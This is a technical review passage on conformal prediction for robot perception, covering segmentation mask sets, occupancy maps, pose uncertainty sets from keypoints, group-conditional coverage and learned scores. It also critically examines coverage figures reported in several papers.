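Dilation assumes that the predicted mask is roughly right and only its edge is uncertain. But a network may merge two parked cars into one object or split one car in two, and adding a margin doesn't correct these errors. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (Lu, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that outputs several different masks, at least one of which should overlap well with the true object.

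The user selects a pixel, and the network returns a mask of the object at that pixel. Most of these networks have a setting, such as a probability cut-off, that changes the mask. Lu and colleagues build the set as follows.

1. Run the network on each calibration pixel with a range of settings, and record which settings give a mask whose IoU with the true object exceeds a target.
2. Find the smallest group of settings such that, for at least 1−α of the calibration pixels, one of them succeeds.
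3. On a new image, run the network with every setting in the group and discard near-duplicate masks.
4. Recompute the IoU target on the calibration data, since discarding masks may have removed the best one.

The method was tested on farm fields in satellite images, cells in microscope images, and vehicles in Cityscapes. The last column of the table shows how often the best single setting succeeded.

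| Objects | Calibration / test pixels | Final IoU target | Target coverage | Measured | Best single setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | 2,476 / 917 | 0.696 | 80% | 79.7% | 66.3% |
| Cells | 925 / 659 | 0.760 | 80% | 83.5% | 80.3% |
| Vehicles | 105 / 121 | 0.842 | 90% | 84.3% | 66.1% |

Most sets contained three masks or fewer, and the largest contained five, for fields. Cells gained little because most of their errors were at the boundary.

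Coverage for vehicles was almost six points below the target. With so few examples, ordinary split conformal prediction would have a standard deviation of about four points, so the shortfall may be due to chance. However, Lu and colleagues choose the settings and recompute the IoU target on the same calibration pixels. This breaks exchangeability, and their proof for this version holds only as the calibration set grows without limit. They also give a version with a finite-sample guarantee, which uses one part of the calibration data to rank the settings and the other to decide how many to keep.

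The method cannot reach every target. For more than 10% of the field pixels, none of the settings produced a mask with an IoU above 0.8, so no group of settings could give 90% coverage at that overlap. More calibration data would not change this. The engineer would have to accept a lower target, try other settings or find a better network.

When a robot receives three candidate masks with no indication of which is right, it can treat all three as occupied to avoid the object. If one of them has an IoU of 0.842, that mask contains at least 84.2% of the object's pixels. The combined area therefore does too, but it may still miss the rest.

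### Obstacles that the map calls free

For a moving robot, the dangerous error is marking an obstacle as free space. With multi-label masks, an engineer can guard against this by treating a pixel as free only if its label set contains no obstacle class. The loss should be the fraction of obstacle pixels that are missed, rather than the fraction of all pixels, because most of a scene is usually free.

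The imbalance is larger in three dimensions. An occupancy map divides space into cells and marks each as empty or occupied. Semantic occupancy networks also predict what occupies each cell, including cells the camera cannot see. *α-OCC* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses SemanticKITTI, a driving dataset that divides the space ahead of a car into 20 cm cubes called voxels. About 92.9% of its voxels are empty and 0.007% belong to people, so a map that marks everything as empty would be right for more than 90% of voxels.

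Su and colleagues calibrate in two steps. First, they compute a threshold from person voxels alone, so that the map marks at least a chosen fraction of them as occupied. The score for this step is low when the network spreads its probability over the occupied classes, and high when nearly all the probability is on "empty". Second, they give each voxel marked as occupied a set of labels, using a separate threshold for each class. The overall guarantee is the product of the two success rates. This requires no independence assumption, because the second rate applies only to voxels that passed the first step.

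In one test on SemanticKITTI, calibration raised the share of person voxels marked as occupied from 20.7% to 30%, but lowered the IoU between predicted and true occupied space from 45.9% to 44.4%. Su and colleagues describe the rise as a 45% improvement, which is correct in relative terms, but the calibrated map still missed about 70% of person voxels. Faulty labels may explain some of these misses. The dataset combines laser scans taken at different times, so a walking person leaves a trail of voxels labelled "person" where nobody is standing any more.

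Su and colleagues also based the permitted error rates for the label sets on the network's own performance, not on a safety requirement. They multiplied each class's existing error rate by a factor such as 0.86. In their example with a factor of 0.9, a network that gets 90% of person voxels wrong is allowed an error rate of 81%. An engineer could require 10% instead, but if the network gives many person voxels scores similar to those of empty ones, the map would have to mark a lot of empty space as possibly occupied. Su and colleagues found that standard conformal methods, which calibrate without the first step, tended to give most voxels a non-empty label set and could block the vehicle.

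A map can also reach high coverage by leaving many locations undecided. Mahajan, Raghavan and Johansson (2026), in *Finite-Sample Conformal Coverage Recovery via Fusion under Degraded Local Guarantees*, simulated five robots that map a building with laser scanners and share their evidence. For each location, the shared map returns "free", "occupied" or both, and "both" always counts as correct. The target coverage was 80%. When all the robots could communicate with each other, coverage was 97.6% and the map gave a single answer for 84.8% of the test locations. When each robot could communicate with only two others, coverage rose to 99.0%, but the map gave a single answer for only 43.6%.

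Mahajan and colleagues prove that the shared map reaches its target if each robot's estimate of its own error rate is high enough. In the simulation, the robots made those estimates from data recorded after the test data, but a robot in operation would not have that later data.

Good coverage of individual cells does not guarantee that a robot's next map contains every obstacle. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) treats a whole environment as one calibration example. Its method adjusts the predicted occupied space with a single number, and increasing that number must only ever enlarge the space. The number can be a margin around boxes or, for a scene-completion network, the amount by which the confidence cut-off is lowered. An environment's score is the smallest value at which the occupied space contains every true obstacle, as seen from all robot locations. The guarantee then covers all obstacles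 in a new environment at once, but an error rate of 5% requires at least 19 fully mapped environments. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) also calibrates on whole environments, and produces a set of possible labels for every map cell the robot detects. Its score must account for every path the robot could take, because a score computed along one path would support a guarantee for that path only.

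For moving obstacles, *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) calibrates regions that should simultaneously contain the future positions of several objects. The guarantee applies only to objects and times listed in advance, so it does not cover unlisted objects or the moments between listed times.

### Obstacles that are not there

Every method that enlarges obstacles also removes free space. Suppose a doorway is 40 pixels wide in the image and the margin is 17 pixels, about what the polyp network needed for τ = 0.99 at 90% coverage. Adding the margin to both sides of the door frame leaves a gap of 6 pixels, so the robot may treat an open door as blocked.

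Mossina and Friedrich (2025), in *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction*, calibrate how much to shrink a mask to limit false positives, the pixels wrongly included in it. They shrink the mask either by raising the score cut-off or by erosion, which removes its outer layer of pixels. The nonconformity score is the least shrinking needed for the remaining false positives to make up at most a fraction τ of the original mask's area.

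On the polyp images, with 250 images for calibration and a target of 90%, both raising the cut-off and erosion came within about three points of the target or exceeded it. With τ = 0.01, the higher cut-off kept 53% of the predicted area on average and erosion kept 27%. With τ = 0.001, they kept 47% and 11%. The original masks met the τ = 0.01 limit in only 16.5% of images and the τ = 0.001 limit in only 0.5%.

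The limit on false pixels is a fraction of the original mask's area, not of the area left after erosion. If erosion reduces a mask to 27% of its area, false pixels amounting to 1% of the original make up almost 4% of the remainder. Mossina and Friedrich show one image in which the remaining mask consists entirely of false pixels. They divide by the original area because the proof requires a quantity that never rises as the mask shrinks, and a fraction of the remainder could rise.

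If the network marks free space instead of obstacles, a false positive is an obstacle pixel marked as free, and shrinking the free-space mask reduces the risk of a collision. An engineer can also calibrate an enlarged and a shrunken obstacle mask and treat the band between them as uncertain. With α = 0.1 for each mask, both guarantees hold together with a probability of at least 80%.

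## Error bounds for object pose

To pick up a drill, a robot arm needs the drill's pose, which consists of three numbers for position and three for orientation, usually relative to the camera. A conformal method outputs a region of poses that contains the true one with a chosen probability. A controller that tolerates a bounded state error can use that region directly.

Many pose estimators work in two stages. A neural network first finds the object's keypoints in the image, which are fixed points on the object, such as the tip of a drill, whose 3D positions come from a computer model. A solver then searches for the pose at which the model's keypoints, projected into the image, fall closest to the detected ones. It returns a single pose without an error margin, and one badly placed keypoint can make that pose very wrong.

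### From keypoints to a set of poses

Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, put a margin around each keypoint and work out which poses are compatible with all the margins. Their network outputs a heatmap for each keypoint, which gives every pixel a probability of being that keypoint's location. Let qₖ be the most probable pixel for keypoint k, pₖ its probability and yₖ the true location. The nonconformity score of an image is

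s = maxₖ pₖ · ‖yₖ − qₖ‖,

where ‖yₖ − qₖ‖ is the error in pixels. The score is large when the network is confidently wrong. A 20-pixel error contributes 2.0 if the peak probability is 0.1, but only 0.4 if it is 0.02.

Split conformal prediction turns these scores into a threshold τ. In a new image, each true keypoint should then lie within a disc of radius τ/pₖ pixels around the predicted one. With τ = 0.6, the radius is 6 pixels for a keypoint with a peak probability of 0.1 and 30 pixels for one with 0.02. Yang and Pavone also test ellipses, measuring the error relative to the spread of the 100 most probable pixels in each heatmap. A heatmap smeared along an edge therefore yields an ellipse stretched along that edge.

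The pose uncertainty set contains every pose that places all the model's keypoints in front of the camera and projects each one inside its disc. Projecting the model at the true pose gives the true keypoints, so the true pose is in the set exactly when all the true keypoints are in their discs. The set therefore has the same coverage as the discs taken together, at least 1 − α, whichever solver the robot uses.

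The set is not convex, so two poses can both pass the test while a pose halfway between them fails. The set can also be empty, if no single pose fits all the discs. An empty set cannot contain the true pose, so under exchangeability this happens with probability at most α, and the robot can treat it as a sign not to trust the estimate.

### An average pose and its worst-case error

A set of poses defined by a list of inequalities is hard to act on, so Yang and Pavone reduce it to one pose and a bound on its error. They pick three keypoints at random, pick a random point in each keypoint's disc, and solve for the poses that would put the keypoints at those points. They keep only the poses that belong to the set. A thousand tries usually leave about 100 poses, which they average.

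The error bound is the largest distance from the average pose to any pose in the set, computed separately for rotation and position. If the set contains the true pose, the average pose's error cannot exceed this distance. Finding a maximum over a non-convex set is difficult, so Yang and Pavone use a semidefinite relaxation, which replaces the problem with a convex one that a computer can solve reliably. The convex problem's maximum is never below the original maximum, so the bound may be too large but not too small.

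A fast version of the relaxation took about 0.1 seconds, but at α = 0.1 it never gave a rotation bound below 100°. A slower version took about 8 seconds and was almost exact for rotation, with a relative gap below 0.1% in 99% of 8,784 test cases. Any remaining looseness in its bounds comes almost entirely from the size of the pose set.

Yang and Pavone tested the method on LineMOD Occlusion, a dataset of 1,214 images of eight objects on a cluttered table, using 200 of the images for calibration. For all eight objects, coverage was close to the target of 90% at α = 0.1 and 60% at α = 0.4, generally within five points. With 200 calibration images, chance alone gives coverage a standard deviation of about 2 points at α = 0.1 and 3.5 points at α = 0.4. The test images included the 200 calibration images, on which coverage is close to the target by construction, but this had little effect on the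 result. At α = 0.1, if coverage on the other images had been 85%, the reported figure would have been about 86%.

The error bounds were less consistent. Yang and Pavone call them reasonably tight for most images, but some rotation bounds were 180°, the largest error possible, and so gave no information about orientation. Most of these came from one object, an egg box that looks much the same from opposite sides and whose orientation the annotators seem to have labelled inconsistently. Its discs had to be about ten times larger than those of the other objects to cover those labels. Yang and Pavone see an advantage in this, because the large bound alerts the user. But coverage for the egg box only means that the set contains the annotators' label, which may not be the box's real orientation.

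The average pose was about as accurate as those of earlier methods. Yang and Pavone count a pose as correct if its projected keypoints are off by less than 5 pixels on average. When a detector supplied the box around each object, 57% to 62% of poses were correct, compared with 61% for PVNet, an established method. With the true boxes, which a robot would not have, 67% to 71% were correct.

### Fitting an ellipsoid to the pose set

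Yang and Pavone's position bound is a single distance, so it describes a sphere. A single camera measures depth much less accurately than sideways position, because moving an object slightly further away barely changes its image. A sphere wide enough for the depth error is therefore much too wide in the other directions. *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation* (Shaikewitz, Georgiou and Carlone, 2026) replaces the sphere with an ellipsoid that can be long in depth and narrow sideways. Its method, SLUE (S-Lemma Uncertainty Estimation), centres the ellipsoid on a pose from any estimator and looks for the smallest one that contains the whole pose set.

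Checking every pose in the set is impossible, so SLUE uses a result from optimization theory, a generalized S-lemma. Write each constraint of the pose set as gᵢ(x) ≤ 0, where x holds the pose, and write the ellipsoid as w(x) ≤ 0. Suppose there are non-negative weights λᵢ for which

w(x) ≤ λ₁g₁(x) + λ₂g₂(x) + … for every x.

For a pose in the set, every term on the right is zero or negative, so w(x) is too, and the pose lies in the ellipsoid. (Equality constraints, such as those that make a matrix a valid rotation, can have weights of either sign.) Finding the weights and the ellipsoid together is a convex problem. Some ellipsoids contain the set even though no such weights exist, so SLUE may return one that is larger than necessary.

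If the weights are polynomials in x, raising their degree gives a series of tighter ellipsoids that converges to the smallest possible one. SLUE also uses squares instead of discs around the keypoints, which simplifies the constraints and speeds up the computation.

Shaikewitz and colleagues tested SLUE on LineMOD Occlusion without the egg box, on household objects from the YCB-Video dataset, and on a drone's video of a remote-controlled racing car. The table gives the median volume of the position ellipsoid at α = 0.1 for three levels of the series.

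| Dataset | First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineMOD Occlusion | 2.7 litres | 0.29 litres | 0.19 litres |
| YCB-Video | 5.8 litres | 0.70 litres | 0.41 litres |
| Drone video | 154 litres | 9.7 litres | 6.1 litres |

The first order took about 40 milliseconds per image, the second 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, and the third about 7 seconds. A sphere of 0.29 litres has a radius of about 4 cm, and one of 9.7 litres about 13 cm, but the ellipsoids extend further than these radii in depth.

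SLUE's position bounds were several orders of magnitude smaller than Yang and Pavone's at both the first and second order, and SLUE computed them about six times faster. The comparison excludes images on which any method failed, including 104 of the 1,691 drone frames.

SLUE's rotation bounds are much weaker. At second order, their median volumes correspond to errors of about 34° in every direction for YCB-Video and 37° for the drone video. For LineMOD Occlusion, two tables in the paper give volumes that differ by a factor of ten, so the error is either 23° or 49°. Yang and Pavone's second-order rotation bounds were about as good. An error of 30° would matter a great deal for a gripper, but less for a drone that only has to follow a car.

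### One threshold for all keypoints, or one for each

Shaikewitz and colleagues state that, contrary to Yang and Pavone, the pose set generally contains the true pose with probability below 1 − α. The two claims differ because the papers calibrate their keypoints differently, and each claim is correct for its own method.

Yang and Pavone score an image by its worst keypoint. If that score is within the threshold, every keypoint is inside its disc, so one threshold covers all of them jointly with probability 1 − α. SLUE's experiments use a separate threshold for each keypoint, which allows each one to fall outside its region in 10% of images. The pose set excludes the true pose whenever any keypoint falls outside its region.

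Suppose an object has ten keypoints, and each misses in 10 of 100 images. If they all miss in the same 10 images, the pose set contains the true pose in the other 90. If no two miss in the same image, every image has one miss and coverage is zero. The union bound, which underlies the Bonferroni correction, allows for this worst case and guarantees only 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0%. If the misses are independent, coverage is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

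The table shows the coverage that Shaikewitz and colleagues measured. The ellipsoids are SLUE's first-order ones.

| Dataset | Target per keypoint | Keypoints | Pose set | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineMOD Occlusion | 90% | 90.7% | 68.5% | 91.1% |
| YCB-Video | 90% | 93.0% | 72.9% | 90.9% |
| Drone video | 90% | 90.9% | 56.5% | 86.5% |
| LineMOD Occlusion | 60% | 60.2% | 15.1% | 45.8% |
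| YCB-Video | 60% | 47.4% | 5.4% | 20.2% |
| Drone video | 60% | 58.3% | 5.6% | 19.5% |

Each object in LineMOD Occlusion has 8 to 11 keypoints, so coverage at the 90% target would be 31% to 43% if misses were independent. The measured coverage was 68.5%, which suggests that keypoints are often missed together. That coverage is still far below the roughly 90% that Yang and Pavone measured on the same dataset with a joint threshold.

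The ellipsoids in the first three rows cover the true pose about 90% of the time only because they contain extra space around the pose set. Shaikewitz and colleagues call this a coincidence, and it disappears at the 60% target. The second-order ellipsoids have 8 to 16 times less volume, so they probably cover the true pose less often, but still at least as often as the pose set does. A 0.29-litre ellipsoid therefore probably has less than 91% coverage.

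The problem lies in the calibration rather than the ellipsoid, since SLUE accepts keypoint margins from any source. With a joint threshold, its ellipsoid would contain the true pose with probability at least 1 − α. An engineer could instead divide α among the keypoints, as De Grancey and colleagues did for the sides of a bounding box. For ten keypoints and α = 0.1, each keypoint gets an error rate of 1%, which requires at least 99 calibration images. With 200 images, each threshold would be the second-largest calibration score. Either change would generally produce larger ellipsoids than the published ones.

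### Calibrating the pose error directly

As Shaikewitz and colleagues acknowledge, a simpler approach is available if the engineer fixes the shape of the region in advance. The engineer runs any pose estimator on the calibration images and uses each estimate's error relative to the true pose as the nonconformity score. Each image has only one score, so no joint coverage problem arises, and the method needs neither keypoints nor a relaxation.

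The score has to combine an angle with a distance. Pathak and Seifi (2026), in *Adaptive Geodesic Conformal Prediction for Egocentric Camera Pose Estimation*, use

s = √(W_R · (rotation error)² + W_T · (position error)²),

where the rotation error is the angle between the true and estimated orientations and the weights W_R and W_T set the exchange rate. Suppose one degree counts as much as one millimetre and the threshold is 5. The region then includes a pose that is off by 5 mm with no rotation error, one that is off by 5° with no position error, and one that is off by 3 mm and 4°.

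This region has the same size for every image, whereas the keypoint discs grow when the heatmaps are uncertain. The usual way to make the size vary with the image is to divide the score by a predicted error. Pathak and Seifi did this for the pose of a head-worn camera, using a small network that predicts each frame's difficulty from the camera's motion. In one test on four people, they predicted the pose 10 frames ahead. Coverage of the quarter of frames with the largest errors rose from 75% to 93%, while overall coverage stayed near 94%. They do not report how much larger the regions became on those frames.

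An engineer could also give depth errors less weight, which stretches the region away from the camera. The shape would still not adapt to how the object appears in a particular image, and the region would never be empty, so the robot would lose the warning that an empty region gives. Neither Yang and Pavone nor Shaikewitz and colleagues compare their bounds with directly calibrated ones, so it is unclear how much the extra geometry improves on the simpler method.

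### Which pose images are exchangeable

Yang and Pavone argue that the LineMOD images are independent, and therefore exchangeable, because of how they were collected. The photographers divided the hemisphere above the objects into equal pieces and took at most one image from each. Yang and Pavone recommend collecting data this way.

Even spacing prevents near-duplicates but does not by itself establish exchangeability. The calibration images must also be drawn at random from the full set, since 200 views from one side of the table would not represent the rest. The 200 images came from a public benchmark's selection, and the measured coverage suggests that they were representative.

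Yang and Pavone point out that frames from a single video are usually not exchangeable, because a new frame resembles the latest calibration frames more than the earliest ones.

Pathak and Seifi's main experiment used existing videos of 12 people in kitchens, calibrating on the first half of each person's frames and testing on the second. They report that coverage averaged only about 60% on the hardest quarter of frames, but this figure follows from their definition of the hardest frames as those with the largest scores. If 90% of all frames are covered, the missed 10% must all fall in that quarter, which leaves 15 of its 25 percentage points covered, or 60%.

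The same arithmetic gives the overall coverage for each person, which ranged from about 81% to 96% depending on the person and the pose predictor. One person's videos contain 56,000 frames, and if that many frames were independent, chance would change coverage by well under one percentage point. The average over everyone was still close to 90%, so it doesn't show the shortfall for some people.

For the drone video, Shaikewitz and colleagues instead drew 200 calibration frames at random from the whole recording and tested on the rest. Any random split makes the calibration and test frames exchangeable, so the keypoint coverage of 90.9% is weak evidence of the coverage on another flight.

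Labelled images from the robot's own surroundings may not exist. For YCB-Video, Shaikewitz and colleagues calibrated on 2,000 synthetic images. They consider this more realistic for a working system, even though it may violate exchangeability. Keypoint coverage was 93.0% at the 90% target but only 47.4% at the 60% target.

Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, found a larger loss of coverage for spacecraft, where labelled images from orbit are unavailable. They calibrated Yang and Pavone's discs on synthetic images and tested them on photographs of a mock-up, taken under diffuse light ("Lightbox") and under a direct lamp ("Sunlamp"). They also calibrated on synthetic images that CycleGAN, an image-translation network, had altered to look like the photographs. The original pose labels still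 apply to these images because CycleGAN changes the spacecraft's appearance but not its position. The table gives the results at a 90% coverage target.

| Test images | Calibration images | Pose covered | Empty set | Non-empty set without the true pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbox | Synthetic | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| Lightbox | Translated | 93.6% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Sunlamp | Synthetic | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
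| Sunlamp | Translated | 92.9% | 4.2% | 2.9% |

The spacecraft can recognize an empty set as a failure, but it has no such sign for the failures in the last column, which affected almost one Sunlamp image in five with synthetic calibration. The loss of coverage also depended heavily on the target coverage. With synthetic calibration, a 95% target gave about 97% coverage on both Lightbox and Sunlamp images, but a 70% target gave only 10% on Lightbox and 1.5% on Sunlamp.

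Translation restored coverage at the 90% target mainly by making the discs much larger. In Chenni and colleagues' example images, the median radius grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. At the 70% target, calibration on translated images still covered 92% and 88% of images, so the network's errors on translated images did not closely match its errors on real ones. Chenni and colleagues stress that the recovered coverage is empirical and has no formal guarantee. They also trained the translation networks on the test photographs, without the pose labels, and a real mission may have no such images before it starts.

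## Errors that an average guarantee allows

Coverage can fail badly for some inputs even when the calibration data match what the robot meets in operation. Suppose that 95% of a delivery robot's scenes are easy and 5% are hard, perhaps because of glare or darkness. The prediction sets contain the truth in 93% of the easy scenes and 33% of the hard ones. Average coverage is then

0.95 × 93% + 0.05 × 33% = 88.35% + 1.65% = 90%.

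The guarantee holds, although the sets miss the truth in two out of three hard scenes. If the operator moves the robot to evening deliveries and half of its scenes are hard, coverage falls to 0.5 × 93% + 0.5 × 33% = 63%. Only the mix of scenes has changed, and the network performs as before on each kind.

Marginal coverage allows all the misses to fall in one group of scenes, so for a group that makes up a fraction p of the data, it guarantees coverage of only 1 − α/p. With α = 0.1, that is 80% for a group containing half of the scenes, and there is no guarantee for a group of 10% or less. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but could be wrong for every patient under 25.

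A shared margin creates such gaps whenever some inputs are noisier than others. In *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression*, Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2023) give an example with two groups of data whose errors have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. One margin covers 80% of the points overall, but 100% of the less noisy group and 60% of the noisier one. If the errors are normally distributed, that margin is about 0.42, while separate margins of 0.13 and 0.64 would cover 80% of each group and be slightly narrower on average.

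### Why no method can cover every single input

An engineer would ideally want conditional coverage for every image:

P(truth in the set | input = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, prove that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. Vovk shows that, for a quantity such as distance, a method with this guarantee would have to return a set of infinite length with probability at least 1 − α at almost every input that has zero probability of recurring exactly. For a classifier, it would have to include each label with probability at least 1 − α at almost every such input. With the 19 Cityscapes classes and α = 0.1, the sets would contain at least 17 labels on average.

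To prove this by contradiction, suppose that α = 0.1 and that a method breaks the rule by returning intervals shorter than 1 m more than 10% of the time in some region of inputs. Take a part of that region that contains only one image in a million. A calibration set of 1,000 images has only about a 0.1% chance of including any of these rare images. Now imagine a second world that differs only on the rare images, where the true distance could be anywhere within many kilometres. Calibration data from the two worlds almost always look the same, so the method returns the same short intervals in both. In the second world those intervals nearly always miss, which pushes the error rate on the rare images above 10%. A guarantee without assumptions has to hold in both worlds, so no method with that guarantee can break the rule.

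If an exact input recurred often, an engineer could calibrate on its repeats and the argument would fail. But a camera almost never takes the same image twice, even though the number of possible digital images is finite. The engineer could also avoid the argument by assuming that similar inputs have similar errors. Under assumptions of this kind, Lei and Wasserman construct sets whose conditional coverage approaches the target as the data grow, but this result guarantees little about coverage with a particular calibration set.

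Barber and colleagues consider a weaker requirement, 1 − α coverage in every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of the data. Split conformal prediction can meet it by running at an error rate of αδ. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at most 0.5% of all scenes are misses. Even if all the misses fall in one group that makes up 5% of scenes, that group's error rate is at most 10%. But every scene gets a margin calibrated for 99.5% coverage, which requires at least 199 calibration examples and is usually much wider than a margin for 90%. Barber and colleagues prove that if no single input value has positive probability, no method that guarantees coverage for every possible group of at least that size can produce meaningfully shorter sets.

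The engineer therefore has to choose the groups in advance and base them on a few features, such as brightness or distance. Grouping each image with all those within some radius of it fails for raw images. Barber and colleagues find the same limit for any method that must work on all exchangeable data, when there are n calibration examples and the inputs have at least 2n + 1 dimensions. A one-megapixel colour image has three million values, so the limit applies to calibration sets of up to about 1.5 million images.

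### When the model is confidently wrong

Scaling the margin by the model's estimate of its error evens out coverage if the estimate is good. But the margin is narrowest where the estimated error is smallest, even if the actual error is large. Yang and Pavone's keypoint discs have the same weakness, since a sharp peak in the wrong place gives a small disc.

Suppose an engineer calibrates a distance network on 19 frames at α = 0.1, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. Each score is the actual error divided by the error the network estimates. On ordinary frames, the score is at most 2. In front of a glass door, however, the network measures the distance to something behind the glass. It estimates an error of 5 cm but is off by 50 or 60 cm, so the score is 10 or 12. The table shows how such frames affect the margins.

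| Glass doors among the 19 frames | Three largest scores | Threshold | Margin at an estimated error of 10 cm | Margin at the glass door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0 | 1.9 | 19 cm | 9.5 cm |
| 1 | 1.9, 2.0, 12 | 2.0 | 20 cm | 10 cm |
| 2 | 2.0, 10, 12 | 10 | 100 cm | 50 cm |

A glass door in one of the 19 frames barely changes the threshold, because one miss in 19 is within the permitted 10%. If two frames contain glass doors, every margin becomes five times as wide, even on frames where the network's high confidence was justified, and the 60 cm error still falls outside its margin.

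The threshold also reflects only how often such errors occurred during calibration. If glass doors appear in 5% of the calibration frames, the threshold stays near 2. In a building where they appear in 30% of frames, coverage is then at most about 70%.

Classifiers have the same problem. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) identifies that standard conformal sets are most likely to fail when the classifier is overconfident and wrong. Grouping inputs by the model's confidence does not solve this, because it puts confident right answers and confident wrong ones in the same group. The method therefore adds a second statistic, the trust score, which measures how well the classifier's answer agrees with nearby training examples.

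Monte Carlo dropout, another way to estimate uncertainty, may be no better. It runs a network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* (2025), a study outside robotics, reports that the estimated uncertainty stays low on unfamiliar inputs, so the intervals are narrow.

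### A threshold for each class or condition

The simplest partial remedy, called Mondrian conformal prediction, is to sort the calibration examples into groups that do not overlap and compute a threshold for each group. Vovk proves that coverage is then at least 1 − α within every group if the examples are exchangeable.

Vovk tested conformal prediction on a spam filter, with 999 messages for calibration, 1,000 for testing and a target error rate of 5%. Over eight random splits, a single threshold gave error rates of 3.6% for genuine email and 9.1% for spam. Separate thresholds for the two classes gave 5.1% and 5.2%, and raised the share of messages that received both labels only from 0.4% to 1.2%.

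With the single threshold, the error rate also varied with content, from 6.7% for messages with few dollar signs to 2.9% for those with many. Using separate thresholds for email and spam does not guarantee equal error rates across these two groups. Similarly, a detector calibrated separately for each object class can still fail at night.

Each group needs its own calibration data, and Vovk advises against groups of fewer than about 100 examples. If night scenes make up 5% of a robot's recordings, collecting 100 of them takes about 2,000 randomly chosen frames. The engineer can instead choose to record at night, since the proof only requires the night examples to be exchangeable with later night scenes. Combining ten object classes, three kinds of weather and two light levels makes 60 groups, which need 6,000 labelled examples at 100 per group.

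The robot also has to know which group each input belongs to. For object classes, it can compare each candidate label's score with that label's own threshold, or use the widest margin among the plausible classes, as Timans and colleagues do for boxes. For weather, it needs a sensor or a classifier. If a rain sensor misses drizzle, the guarantee for rain applies only to the frames that the sensor marks as rainy.

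If every group has 90% coverage, any mix of the groups does too. With separate thresholds, the delivery robot would keep 90% coverage on evening deliveries, as long as the hard scenes stayed the same. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) also proves a coverage guarantee for when only the proportions of the groups change.

### Groups that overlap

A frame can belong to several groups at once, such as dark frames and rainy frames. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) replaces the single threshold with one that depends on the input. In the simplest version, each group adds an amount to a default threshold. For example, if the default is 10 cm, night adds 8 cm and rain adds 5 cm, then the threshold on a rainy night is 23 cm.

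The method finds these amounts by quantile regression, which fits a curve so that a chosen fraction of the scores, here 90%, lies below it. Ordinary quantile regression can fall well short of the target on new data. Gibbs and colleagues therefore include the new input in the fit and try out possible values for its unknown score. If the examples are i.i.d., coverage in each chosen group G then satisfies

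1 − α ≤ P(truth in the set | input in G) ≤ 1 − α + m/((n+1) · P(G)),

where m is the number of groups and P(G) is the fraction of inputs that belong to G. A randomized version achieves exactly 1 − α.

The lower bound holds for any n, so too little data makes the sets larger than necessary. Suppose there are five groups and night scenes make up 5% of the data. The bounds place coverage at night between 90% and 100% with 999 calibration examples, and between 90% and 91% with 9,999. The guarantee applies to night and rain separately, but applies to rainy nights only if the engineer lists them as a separate group. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends this kind of guarantee to overlapping groups that depend on both the input and the true label, such as pedestrians at night.

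Gibbs and colleagues tested their method on community crime data, using 650 communities for calibration and 694 for testing. They weighted the results by the share of each of four racial groups in a community's population. Coverage reached the 90% target under every weighting, whereas a single threshold reached it only on the unweighted average. A more flexible version of the method cannot guarantee exact coverage for every kind of input, but it estimates how far coverage will deviate from the target. It correctly predicted that coverage would be too low in communities with older populations. A robotics engineer could use such an estimate to identify which conditions need more calibration data.

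A second experiment, on microscope images of cells, is closer to robot perception because the groups were hidden. The images came from 51 laboratory runs with slightly different conditions. Gibbs and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate which run an image came from, then used its probabilities as the features that set the threshold. Coverage was close to the target for every run and cell type, while a single threshold gave very uneven coverage. An engineer could do the same with a classifier that recognizes the building or the camera. However, the calibration and test images came from the same 14 runs, so the result does not show that coverage would hold in a new run or building.

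Adding groups or features also has a cost. Gibbs and colleagues find that richer sets of conditions lead to larger prediction sets.

### Learned scores

An engineer can also train a network to predict how wide each margin should be, instead of choosing groups. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2025) does this for object detectors. The network receives 13 features of each predicted box, including its position, size, shape and confidence score, and outputs a width for each coordinate. Training rewards narrow intervals and penalizes coverage that strays too far from about 90%. Calibration then multiplies all the widths by a single threshold.

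The table compares the results with standard conformal prediction for one detector, ResNeXt-101-FPN, at a 90% target.

| Dataset | Coverage, standard | Coverage, learned | Interval width, standard | Interval width, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 90.0% | 90.2% | 90.6 pixels | 41.9 pixels |
| BDD100K | 91.9% | 89.6% | 59.8 pixels | 28.8 pixels |
| Cityscapes | 91.2% | 88.7% | 100.0 pixels | 53.8 pixels |

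The intervals are about half as wide, although on BDD100K and Cityscapes a small part of the gain may come from lower coverage.

Coverage still depends on object size, at 94.2% for small objects and 84.7% for large ones, partly because Kumar and colleagues set training targets of 90% and 85%. They argue that fixed margins often protect small objects too little. But the baseline intervals probably covered small objects at least as often as the learned ones, since on COCO they were about 70 pixels wide for small objects, compared with 15. Lower coverage of large objects is a strange choice for a robot, because an object that looks large is often close.

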